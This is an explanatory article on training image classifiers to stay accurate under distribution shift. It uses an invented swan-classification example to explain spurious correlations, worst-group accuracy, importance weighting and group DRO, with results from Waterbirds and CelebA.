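# Black swans and image classifiers: training for robustness to distribution shift

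## A classifier that has seen almost only white swans

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "swan" or "not a swan". An algorithm trains the program on photographs that people have already labelled, adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody writes its rule by hand. The trained classifier works very well on photographs like those it was trained on, but it can fail badly on other kinds. Much research goes into training methods meant to make classifiers robust, meaning accurate even when the kind of photograph changes.

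Suppose someone trains a program to decide from a photograph whether a bird is a swan, using 2,000 pictures in which nearly all the swans are white. We will call this the swan task. The counts below are invented for illustration. The last column gives the score of a very crude rule that answers "swan" if the bird is white and "not a swan" otherwise.

| Birds in the photographs | Number | Right answers from the colour rule |
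|---|---|---|
| White swans | 990 | 990 |
| Black swans | 10 | 0 |
| Dark birds of other kinds (coots, cormorants) | 990 | 990 |
| White birds of other kinds (egrets, farmyard geese) | 10 | 0 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,980 (99%) |

The rule is right 99 times in 100 and wrong about every black swan. Anyone who looks only at the average will think the program nearly finished. Take it to a lake in Western Australia with 500 black swans and 500 coots, though, and it will get the coots right and all the swans wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin. (A real network need not settle on colour alone. It may pick up something about necks and bills as well, and catch some of the black swans. The colour rule is the worst case.)

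Colour is an attribute here, meaning a property of the image other than its label. A group is all the images that share a label and an attribute value, so the table has four groups. A group label records which group an image belongs to. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst, which is zero for the colour rule.

### Training and testing

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers. The labelled photographs form the training set. For each photograph, the network assigns a probability to each possible label, and a loss function expresses how far these probabilities are from the true label as a single number. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label. If the bird is a swan and the network gave "swan" 90%, the loss is about 0.1; if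 it gave "swan" 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Unlike accuracy, which counts only right and wrong answers, the loss changes slightly whenever the network's adjustable numbers do, so the algorithm can calculate which way to adjust them.

Standard training chooses the network $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training photographs, where $x_i$ is a photograph and $y_i$ its label:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i, f(x_i))$$

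Minimizing the average loss over the training photographs is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. *Footprints of Data in a Classifier* (2024) notes that ERM assumes the training data reflect the true distribution. Every photograph has the same weight in the average, so the ten black swans together carry 0.5% of the total weight.

Developers test a network on photographs held back from training, since it might have memorised the ones it trained on. Suppose the maker of the swan classifier shuffles the 2,000 photographs and holds back 200. On average one of the 200 will show a black swan, and about one time in three none will. The colour rule scores about 99% on this test too, because black swans are about as rare in the test set as in the whole collection. Making the test set bigger does not help. Another 2,000 photographs from the same source would contain about ten black swans, and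 the rule would again score about 99%.

Measuring accuracy on black swans separately would expose the fault, but that requires group labels and a reasonable number of black swans. If the test set has only one, the measured accuracy on the group can only be 0% or 100%. If the source data has none, accuracy on the group can't be measured from it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules work on both the training set and a test set of the same kind. A classifier can use the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or the object's location. Testing on more pictures of that kind can't show which of these rules it learned, but the pixel-counting rule would fail on pictures with objects of random size. People typically go by shape, but a simple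 neural network trained on these pictures learned the location rule.

Large benchmarks have the same blind spot by design. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly competition on a 1,000-class subset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they took the training images straight from ImageNet, then gathered more images by the same strategy and split these at random into a test set and a validation set (used to compare versions of a model before the final test). The added images could be up to three years newer than the training images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), but they were similar enough that a high score mainly shows how a model does on more photographs of the same sort.

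### When the mix changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of images in training and the mix in use. *Robustness quantification* (2025) gives two examples, a classifier moved from one hospital to another and a classifier trained on colour images but used on black-and-white ones, and adds that people often ignore the problem by tacitly assuming that the two mixes are equal. Not every shift does harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, conversely expects a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs to handle similar pictures in colour. Neither source reports a test, but the two expectations are consistent, because a network trained without colour cannot have learned to rely on it.

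The swan task involves a particular sort of distribution shift, subpopulation shift, in which the groups stay as they are and only their proportions change. (Researchers usually speak of domain shift when the images come from a new source, such as a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set.) Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training mix as a weighted sum of groups and the mix in use as the same sum with other weights:

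$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{use}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

$P_g$ stands for the images of group $g$. In the invented collection, the weights $\alpha_g$ are 0.495 for white swans, 0.005 for black swans, 0.495 for dark other birds and 0.005 for white other birds. On the Australian lake, the weights $\beta_g$ are 0.5 for black swans, 0.5 for dark other birds and zero for the rest. The developer does not know $\beta_g$ in advance, so the aim is a classifier whose loss stays low under the worst possible mix. The loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mix consists entirely of the worst group, which is why worst-group accuracy is of interest.

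Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic types of subpopulation shift. The table gives a swan version of each, again with invented training counts. When the classifier is in use, all four groups are equally common.

| Type of shift | White swans | Black swans | White other birds | Dark other birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 990 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Attribute imbalance | 990 | 10 | 990 | 10 |
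| Class imbalance | 10 | 10 | 990 | 990 |
| Unseen attribute | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The colour rule works on the training data because of a spurious correlation, which is a link between an attribute and a label that holds in training but not in use. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to classify hair as blond or not blond, has the same problem. Very few of the blond people in it are men, and models typically learn to use the "man" feature, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) gives the example of cows and camels, which a model may tell apart by the background instead of the animal.

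Under attribute imbalance, colour does not help predict the label, because 99% of both swans and other birds are white. But the network has only 20 dark birds from which to learn what a dark bird's neck or bill looks like, and Yang and colleagues' analysis predicts lower confidence on such images.

Class imbalance concerns only the labels. If 20 of 2,000 birds are swans, a program that always answers "not a swan" scores 99% but misses every swan, black or white.

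In the last row, the training set contains no dark birds, so dark plumage is an unseen attribute, meaning a value that is absent from training but appears when the classifier is used. Yang and colleagues use the term "attribute generalization" for coping with unseen attributes.

The first three rows differ only in a few proportions. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) models subpopulation shift with the same kind of proportions, namely the share of images with each label and, within each label, the share whose attribute matches it. If white matches "swan" and dark matches "not a swan", the spurious correlation has half the images labelled "swan" and a 99% match rate within both labels. Attribute imbalance differs only in that the match rate among the other birds is 1%.

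Real datasets tend to mix the types. Yang and colleagues count three of the four, all but the unseen attribute, in Waterbirds, a standard test set of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the smallest group is 0.3% of the training images, so half a percent of black swans is plausible.

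### Rare and absent

Coverage, meaning whether and how often each group appears in the training data, matters most for black swans. If the data contains ten black swans and 990 white ones, a developer can count each black swan 99 times to give the two groups equal weight in the average loss. The network may still memorise the ten pictures or learn too little from them, but they show that a swan can be black, and a training method can try to make more use of that information.

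Multiplying the black swan photographs in a training set does nothing if there are none. A thousand photographs of white swans fit both the rule "a swan is a large long-necked water bird" and the rule "a swan is a large long-necked white water bird", and no amount of work on the photographs will decide between them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the training data and the later data are related. Its example is a world in which all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats, while the pictures stay the same and so give no sign of the change. When the training set has no black swans, the information needed to classify one correctly must come from elsewhere, for instance from an assumption built into the method or from pretraining, a first round of training on a large general image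 collection. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods in 2023 and found that they helped against spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with attributes unseen in training.

"Absent" can mean two things here. The training set may have no dark birds of any kind, as in the table, or it may have 990 coots and cormorants but no black swans, so that every dark bird is labelled "not a swan". I expect the second set to be harder to learn from, if only because no dark bird in it breaks the colour rule.

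The Roman poet Juvenal used "black swan" to mean something practically nonexistent, and Europeans kept the expression until Dutch sailors found black swans in Western Australia in 1697. Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan* (2007) used the phrase for events that are rare, consequential and unforeseen, a much broader meaning than it has in the swan task.

Hector Levesque applies Taleb's sense of "black swan" to machine intelligence in Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). He criticizes the habit of handling the common cases first and stopping at, say, 99.9%. He imagines a trillion numbers, nearly all of them small, whose average of 100,000 is due to a thousand gigantic ones. After a billion samples, the average seems to have settled at 10,000, which is still wrong by a factor of ten. Levesque's rare cases dominate the average once someone finds them, but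 the black swans in the swan task barely move the average even when all ten are seen, so a developer can miss the problem without any bad luck in sampling.

### Who collected the photographs

People in Western Australia did not need Dutch sailors to tell them about black swans. Which birds are rare or absent in a collection likewise depends on who put it together and where they looked, and ImageNet has a neat example. The full list of its 1,000 competition classes, in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, contains exactly one swan: class 100, "black swan, Cygnus atratus". A drake and a goose are close by in the list, but there is no class for a white swan. Every class in the 2012 version has at least 732 training images, so a network trained on it gets hundreds of pictures labelled "black swan" and has no correct label to give the white bird on an English village pond. (Strictly, this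 is a missing label and not a missing attribute.)

For the first competition, Russakovsky and colleagues drew classes at random from ImageNet's categories and then removed the obscure ones by hand. They also allowed no class to contain another, so the list could not have both "swan" and "black swan", though it could have had a separate class for a white species. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The resulting list had 120 dog breeds and one swan species.

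In other parts of the list, the gaps follow geography. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked ecologists to review the wild animals in the validation set. Of the 25 bird species that have their own class, 60% live in the United States, which has 8.4% of the world's bird species. The class "jay" is closer to the swan task, because every picture in it shows a jay but 62% show the blue jay, a North American bird and one of 49 jay species. Luccioni and Rolnick suspect that the geographic bias comes from the image searches used to build ImageNet, since web results favour some regions, especially for searches in English. They warn that a model trained on this class may do poorly on the other 48 species, many of which look nothing like a blue jay, but they did not measure any model's accuracy on jays.

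## Why skewed training data produces the error

In the invented collection of 2,000 photographs, 990 of the 1,000 dark birds are not swans. A classifier that takes this into account makes fewer mistakes on the collection than one that ignores it, so the error on black swans can arise without a bug or a careless developer. Basic probability theory shows how large the error can get and how much of it a developer can correct.

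### The probability that a dark bird is a swan

Yang and colleagues split each image $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which go with the label both in training and in use, and attributes $a$, whose link with the label may change. In the swan task the bird's shape is the core feature and its colour is the attribute. Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of the evidence given a label into the probability of the label given the evidence, then gives a product of three terms:

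$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

The core term measures how common the shape is among birds labelled $y$, relative to all birds. The attribute term does the same for the colour, but only among birds of that shape. The class term is the label's share of the photographs.

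Suppose the classifier detects a swan-like shape in 90% of swans and 10% of other birds, whatever their colour. It misses some swans because, for example, they are asleep with their necks folded away. For a black swan whose shape it does detect, the core term is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the class term is 0.5, so shape alone gives a 90% probability that the bird is a swan. But the training set contains 1,000 birds with a detected swan-like shape, made up of 900 swans (9 of them black) and 100 other birds (99 of them dark). Dark birds are 1% of the swans in this group and 10.8% of the whole group. The attribute term is therefore 0.01/0.108, or about 0.09, which lowers the probability to 8%.

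The same calculation works for other training sets:

| Training set | Core term | Attribute term | Class term | Probability that the bird is a swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups equal | 1.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Spurious correlation | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Attribute imbalance | 1.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Class imbalance | 8.3 | 1 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Dark coots but no black swans | 1.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
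| No dark birds at all | 1.8 | 0/0 | 0.5 | undefined |

Class imbalance hurts white swans as much as black ones because it doesn't depend on colour. Under attribute imbalance, the attribute term is exactly 1, so the probabilities don't explain the lower confidence that Yang and colleagues predict. Any loss must come from the shortage of dark birds in the training data.

If the training set has coots but no black swans, the attribute term is zero, and even a very swan-like shape cannot make up for it. If the training set has no dark birds, the formula is undefined.

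Colour affects the prediction only because shape leaves some doubt about the class. If only swans had a swan-like shape, the attribute term under the spurious correlation would be 1. Further attributes make the problem worse, because each one that is independent of the others adds its own factor. If nearly all the training swans were white and on water, a black swan on a lawn has two low factors, one for colour and one for background.

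### A model with shape and colour

The 8% came from a shape detector with only two outputs, yes or no. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* uses a model with graded evidence that is still small enough to solve. Each photograph supplies two measurements, one of shape and one of colour, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The centre of the curve is positive for a swan's shape or for white plumage, and negative otherwise. The separability $m$ of a measurement is the squared distance of the centre from zero, in units of the curve's spread. A larger $m$ means the property is easier to read.

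If $m_1 = 2$ for shape and $m_2 = 4$ for colour, shape alone identifies 92% of swans, and colour alone distinguishes white from dark 98% of the time. The exact values are arbitrary, but making the attribute easier to distinguish than the label is realistic. The paper fitted the model to networks trained on three image datasets and one text dataset, and the attribute was more separable than the label in all four.

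The classifier adds up the evidence from shape and $\tau$ times the evidence from colour, and answers "swan" if the total is positive. The scaling is such that each piece of evidence has mean $\pm m$ and variance $m$. For a white swan the total therefore has mean $m_1+\tau m_2$, for a black swan $m_1-\tau m_2$, and in both cases the variance is $m_1+\tau^2 m_2$. The accuracy is the probability that the total falls on the right side of zero:

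$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1+s\,\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $s$ is $+1$ where colour agrees with the label (white swans, dark birds of other species) and $-1$ where it disagrees (black swans, white birds of other species). The paper's formula has the wrong sign for images with the negative label. The version above follows from the means and the variance, and it reproduces the paper's accuracy of 0.921 for a balanced training set.

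Let $\alpha$ be the share of training images in which colour agrees with the label, and let half the images show swans. Training picks the $\tau$ with the highest average accuracy, which is $\alpha$ times the accuracy for $s=+1$ plus $1-\alpha$ times the accuracy for $s=-1$. The derivative of the fraction inside $\Phi$ with respect to $\tau$ is $m_1m_2(s-\tau)/(m_1+\tau^2m_2)^{3/2}$. Setting the derivative of the average to zero and rearranging leaves

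$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{1+\tau}=\exp\!\left(\frac{2m_1m_2\tau}{m_1+\tau^2m_2}\right)$$

If all the images agree, the solution is $\tau=1$. The other values need a computer or some patience.

| Training images in which colour disagrees with the label | Weight on colour, τ | Accuracy on black swans | Accuracy on agreeing images | Average on the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
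| 0% | 1 | 21% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.71 | 34% | 99% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.34 | 65% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 76% | 98% | 95% |
| 50% | 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

When 1% of the images disagree, as in the invented collection, the classifier gets only 34% of black swans right. That figure passes 50% only when about 2.3% of the images disagree. Making the classifier ignore colour would raise its black-swan accuracy to 92%, but would lower its average accuracy on the training mix from 99% to 92%. Standard training optimizes only that average, so the classifier keeps relying on colour.

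The result depends a lot on which property is easier to detect. When shape has a separability of 4 and colour has 2, the classifier recognises 79% of black swans even though its training data contained none.

The model also assumes unlimited data, so only the share of black swans matters. It gives the same 34% for ten black swans in 2,000 photographs as for ten million in two billion. In a real collection, having only ten pictures of black swans is a second problem, and it needs a different remedy from their small share.

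### Giving rare birds more weight

The usual remedy for a wrong share is importance weighting. It multiplies the loss on each photograph by the ratio of how common such photographs are in use to how common they are in training. For a group $g$ with share $\alpha_g$ in training and $\beta_g$ in use, the weight is $\beta_g/\alpha_g$. If $L_g$ is the average loss on the group, the weighted training loss is

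$$\sum_g \alpha_g\,\frac{\beta_g}{\alpha_g}\,L_g=\sum_g\beta_g L_g$$

which is exactly the loss on the mix in use. If all four groups are equally common in use, each black swan in the invented collection has a weight of 0.25/0.005 = 50, and each white swan has a weight of about 0.5. In the Gaussian model these weights bring $\tau$ down to zero and black-swan accuracy up to 92%.

Much of the theory concerns covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of a label given the input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines the weight for each input as its density in deployment divided by its density in training. The swan task violates the covariate shift assumption because the same dark, swan-like bird had an 8% probability of being a swan under one mix and 90% under another. Group weights still work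 because the label is part of what defines each group, but they require group labels and some idea of the mix in deployment.

Because the training share is in the denominator, the weight grows without limit as the share approaches zero. One black swan in 2,000 photographs gets a weight of 500, and one in a million gets 250,000. The weighted loss is still right on average over many possible collections, but in any single collection it depends heavily on which black swans are included. A common measure of this effect is the number of photographs divided by the average squared weight, which here equals $\sum_g\beta_g^2/\alpha_g$. By this measure, the 2,000 invented photographs are equivalent to about 79 from a balanced collection. With one black swan and one white bird of another kind instead of ten of each, they are equivalent to 8.

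Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) pointed out simple cases in which importance weighting fails. They proved learning guarantees for unbounded weights, provided the average squared weight is bounded. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) argues that this condition often fails in practice, and that the classifier may then be overly sensitive to a single training example.

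Statisticians therefore often correct only part of the shift. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes weights that are calculated by dividing by a blend of the two distributions instead of the training distribution alone. If the mix in use makes up a tenth of the blend, no weight can exceed 10, and a black swan's weight falls from 50 to about 8.5. Developers can also raise the weights to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian model with 1% disagreeing images, $\lambda=0.5$ gives about 75% accuracy on black swans, compared with 34% without weights and 92% with full weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that a larger $\lambda$ corrects more of the shift but increases the variance, and that the best value depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as the severity of the shift and the noise in the data.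 Testing values on held-out photographs isn't a reliable way to choose one unless the developer weights those photographs too, because they have the same skew as the training set.

Neural networks add a difficulty of their own. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights had a clear effect early in training, but that it faded as training went on. For most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A student replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached consistent conclusions. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory for the case where the network can separate the training data. Roughly, a large network can fit every training photograph, including the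 ten black swans, and drive all the losses towards zero. Fifty times almost nothing is still almost nothing, so the weights stop making much difference. The 2018 experiments restored part of the effect with L2 regularization, a penalty on large network parameters. (Later methods such as group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, face the same difficulty.)

### Too few pictures

Even perfect weights can't add information about black swans that the ten photographs don't contain. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved a limit of this kind. They consider a majority group and a minority group, say white birds and dark birds, with $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ training images, and test on an equal mix of both. The probability of each label varies smoothly with a single feature.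 If $o$ is the overlap between the groups' feature distributions, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), then for any training method there is some problem on which its expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least

$$\frac{1}{200\,\bigl(n_{\text{min}}(2-o)+n_{\text{maj}}\,o\bigr)^{1/3}}$$

With no overlap, the bound doesn't depend on the number of majority images, so adding more white birds doesn't change it. Halving it takes eight times as many dark birds. The proof is for the worst case, and for 20 dark birds and no overlap the bound is only about 0.15 percentage points. The theorem is therefore informative about how slowly the error falls, but not very informative about its size.

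Chatterji and colleagues' experiment with real images gives a better idea of the size of the effect. They started with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, used weighted losses, and tested on equal numbers of both. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding only cats brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio was less than two points better than adding only dogs.

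### No black swans and no white geese

Removing the ten black swans and the ten white birds of other kinds from the invented collection leaves only white swans and dark birds of other kinds. If every photograph shows both shape and colour clearly, the rules "white" and "swan-shaped" label all of them correctly, with the same loss. The rules give different labels only to black swans and white birds of other kinds, which no longer contribute to the average loss. Importance weighting can't correct for this because it would require dividing by these birds' share of the training data, which is zero.

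No training method can avoid this error using the photographs alone. Suppose two worlds have identical training photographs, but the dark swan-shaped birds on the Australian lake are swans in one world and an unrelated species with the same build in the other. A training method would return the same classifier in both worlds, and the classifier would be wrong in one world about every such bird it got right in the other. Most people find the first world far more plausible because they know, from information outside the photographs, that related animals often differ in colour but seldom in body plan.

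The Gaussian model has a unique best weight on colour ($\tau=1$) even when no image disagrees, because its measurements of colour and shape are both noisy. A blend of the two gets 99% of the training mix right, against 98% for colour alone and 92% for shape alone. The noise therefore breaks the tie between colour and shape, but in favour of a blend that misses 79% of black swans.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) shows with actual networks that different features can fit the same training data equally well. Its method trains one network with two output heads that must both fit the training labels but otherwise differ from each other. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the heads started out similar, then diverged until they relied on entirely different features while still fitting the data. Networks trained independently all used a roughly equal mix of the features, so comparing several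 of them would not have revealed the alternatives. Sixteen additional labels were enough to identify the better head.

Without such labels, the choice has to rest on an assumption. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) mentions expert knowledge, such as that used in designing the network, and different kinds of data, such as images from several environments or counterfactual examples. Recolouring the training photographs, or requiring answers that don't change with colour, amounts to assuming that colour is irrelevant to the label. That is true in the swan task, but the same assumption would harm a classifier meant to tell black swans from white ones.

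### Which photographs to add

If the developer can collect more photographs, the obvious target is a balanced set with 25% in each group. That may be expensive when black swans are hard to find, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* examines whether balance is necessary. With both separabilities at 2, the paper computes adjusted accuracy, the unweighted average of the four group accuracies, for $49^3$ (about 118,000) training mixes. The balanced mix reaches 0.921 and the 90th percentile is 0.918, so about a tenth of the mixes come within 0.003 of the balanced one.

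Some of these mixes are far from balanced. In the model, the attribute-imbalance set, with 990 white and 10 dark birds under each label, does exactly as well as the balanced set. Colour carries no information about the label in either set, so the best $\tau$ is zero in both. No mix can do better than the balanced one in the model, because training on it already finds the best linear rule for the balanced test.

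A few mixes did slightly better than the balanced one. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, a pretrained network scored 0.953 after training on the balanced mix and between 0.959 and 0.966 after training on the best tenth of 343 mixes. Those top scores are partly luck, because they were picked from so many trials. When the top mixes were run again with three random seeds, they scored between 0.954 and 0.965, so their advantage is about one percentage point at most.

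The paper also derives which change to the current training mix would raise adjusted accuracy fastest, and compares it with moving straight towards balance. Translated into birds, one of its starting points has 1,124 white swans, 28 black swans, 6,404 white other birds and 1,444 dark other birds. After 15 rounds of changing the mix, worst-group accuracy on the synthetic Waterbirds was 73% with the derived direction and 66% with the balancing one. On a subset of CelebA, the figures were 64% and 52%. The derived direction did better in all 12 combinations of dataset and starting point.

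The comparison favours the derived direction somewhat, since the researchers chose starting points for which their theory predicted a large gap. Each of the 12 combinations had only three runs, and the difference in adjusted accuracy after 15 rounds was statistically significant at the 5% level in seven of them. All three starting points also have labels in very unequal numbers. The researchers concede that their method offers no better guidance than balancing for a pure spurious correlation with equal numbers of each label, as in the invented collection, so the developer of the swan classifier should just look for more black swans and white geese.

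When the developer can only copy existing photographs, the choice of target matters in a different way. From the starting point above, copying images until every group had 6,404 meant using each of the 28 rarest images about 229 times. Worst-group accuracy was 37%, against 38% with no copying at all. The derived target copied the rarest images only about 31 times each and reached 54%. In terms of birds, that target has 42% white swans, 6% black swans, 46% white other birds and 6% dark other birds. It makes the two labels about equally common and colour nearly useless for telling them apart, but it leaves dark birds rare. (The paper also tried discarding images until the groups were equal, but its figures for that can't be right, since they put the worst group above the average of all groups.)

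### Where the linear Gaussian model falls short

The classifier in the model is linear and can only add up evidence in fixed proportions, while the best possible rule for the same data is curved. If colour agrees with the label in 99% of images, even the blackest plumage is evidence of at most 99 to 1 against a swan, and a sufficiently clear shape should override it. The linear rule doesn't limit the evidence from colour in this way. With separabilities of 2 and 4, and colour disagreeing with the label in 1% of images, the curved rule recognises about 48% of black swans, compared with 34% for the linear one. Neural networks can learn curved rules, so the table of accuracies may be too pessimistic, but it also leaves out memorisation and small samples, which make the error worse.

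The model's two measurements are also fixed in advance, whereas a network has to learn what to measure, and the effect of a group's share depends on what it learns. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images and text, then retrained the last layer on mixes in which one group's share ran from 0 to 100%. One task was to tell even digits from odd ones, with the digits coloured red or green. Accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many were used in retraining, even when there were none. But accuracy on digits below five dropped sharply when those digits were left out of retraining.

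Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the two groups lie in the network's features. They prove that if the features barely distinguish the groups among examples with the same label, retraining the last layer on a different mix of the groups can't change either group's accuracy by much more than it changes the overall accuracy. In the Gaussian model this corresponds to $m_2=0$, where the accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{m_1})$ whatever the training mix. Their medical datasets show both patterns. Patient age made no difference in chest X-rays, but a skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its retraining set had none from that source.

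This is only partly encouraging for classifying black swans, because the digit network had seen both colours in its first round of training, and colour was unrelated to whether a digit was even. In the invented collection, colour predicts the label 99% of the time, and standard training favours features that preserve colour information.

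## Experiments with a rare group and known group labels

A developer who has a few photographs of black swans, and knows which ones they are, can give them more weight in training. Most experiments on this case use two image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA, and compare standard training with reweighting and with group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, adapted CelebA into a similar test and presented the group DRO algorithm that later researchers use. Later work disputes how much of the reported improvement is due to group DRO itself.

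### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which includes each bird's species and outline. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of a lake, an ocean or a forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, have the label "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds a land background. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the size of each group, but with "land" and "water" swapped. The table below corrects this.

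| 4,795 training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

The background corresponds to plumage colour in the swan task, and the 56 waterbirds on land correspond to the black swans. They make up 5% of the waterbirds, compared with 1% for black swans in the invented collection. But only 1.6% of the birds on a land background are waterbirds, so a network that classifies by background is rarely wrong about birds on land.

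Pasting birds onto backgrounds produces artificial pictures, but it lets researchers choose the size of every group. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land, which gives enough waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, so the average still reflects the skewed training mix.

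CelebA has 162,770 training portraits. The label is whether the person is blond, the attribute is gender, and the 1,387 blond men are the black swans. Being a man is strong evidence that a person is not blond, since only 2% of the men are, but being a woman is far from enough to predict blond hair, since only 24% of the women have it.

The experiments use a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet, so the scores below don't show what a network could learn from 56 pictures alone.

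### Reweighting by group size

The simplest way to use group labels is importance weighting that gives all groups the same total weight. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues did this by drawing from each group with equal probability instead of multiplying losses, because an earlier comparison had found sampling more effective. In a round of 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land comes up about 21 times, while each landbird on land comes up about once every three rounds.

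Equal weights don't necessarily produce equal accuracy, since some groups are harder to classify than others. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training according to how well the network is doing on each group.

### How group DRO works

Reweighting optimizes for one particular mix, in which all groups are equally common. Group DRO optimizes for the worst of all possible mixes. If $P_g$ stands for the images of group $g$ and there are $m$ groups, the set of possible mixes is

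$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g=1\Big\}$$

Since the worst mix consists entirely of the worst group, the search through infinitely many mixes reduces to a comparison of $m$ numbers:

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta)]=\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta)]$$

Training adjusts the network parameters $\theta$ to make this maximum as small as possible, using each group's training images in place of $P_g$. This requires a group label for every training image, but the finished classifier takes only the photograph as input.

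A developer could allow a wider set of distributions, such as all those within some distance of the training distribution. This would cover more kinds of shift, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that training may then optimize for implausible cases. Using groups limits the set based on the developer's knowledge of what is likely to change, such as plumage.

One way to minimize the maximum is to find the worst group at each step and train on that group only. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and changes the weights gradually. It starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

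1. Draw images, with the same probability for each group, and calculate the loss $\ell_g$ on each group.
2. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Adjust $\theta$ in the direction that reduces $\sum_g q_g\ell_g$.

Take just two groups, white swans with a loss of 0.1 and black swans with a loss of 2.0. Both weights start at 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. Step 2 gives

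$$0.5\,e^{0.5\times 0.1}\approx 0.526,\qquad 0.5\,e^{0.5\times 2.0}\approx 1.359$$

Dividing by the sum, 1.885, gives weights of about 0.28 for white swans and 0.72 for black swans. If the losses are the same in the next batch, the weights become 0.13 and 0.87. Each such batch multiplies the ratio of the black-swan weight to the white-swan weight by $e^{0.5\times 1.9}$, or about 2.6, where 1.9 is the difference between the losses. If the loss on black swans later falls below the loss on white swans, the same rule shifts weight back to the white swans.

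The extra computation is less than 5% per pass through the data. When the loss is convex, so every local minimum is global, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them.

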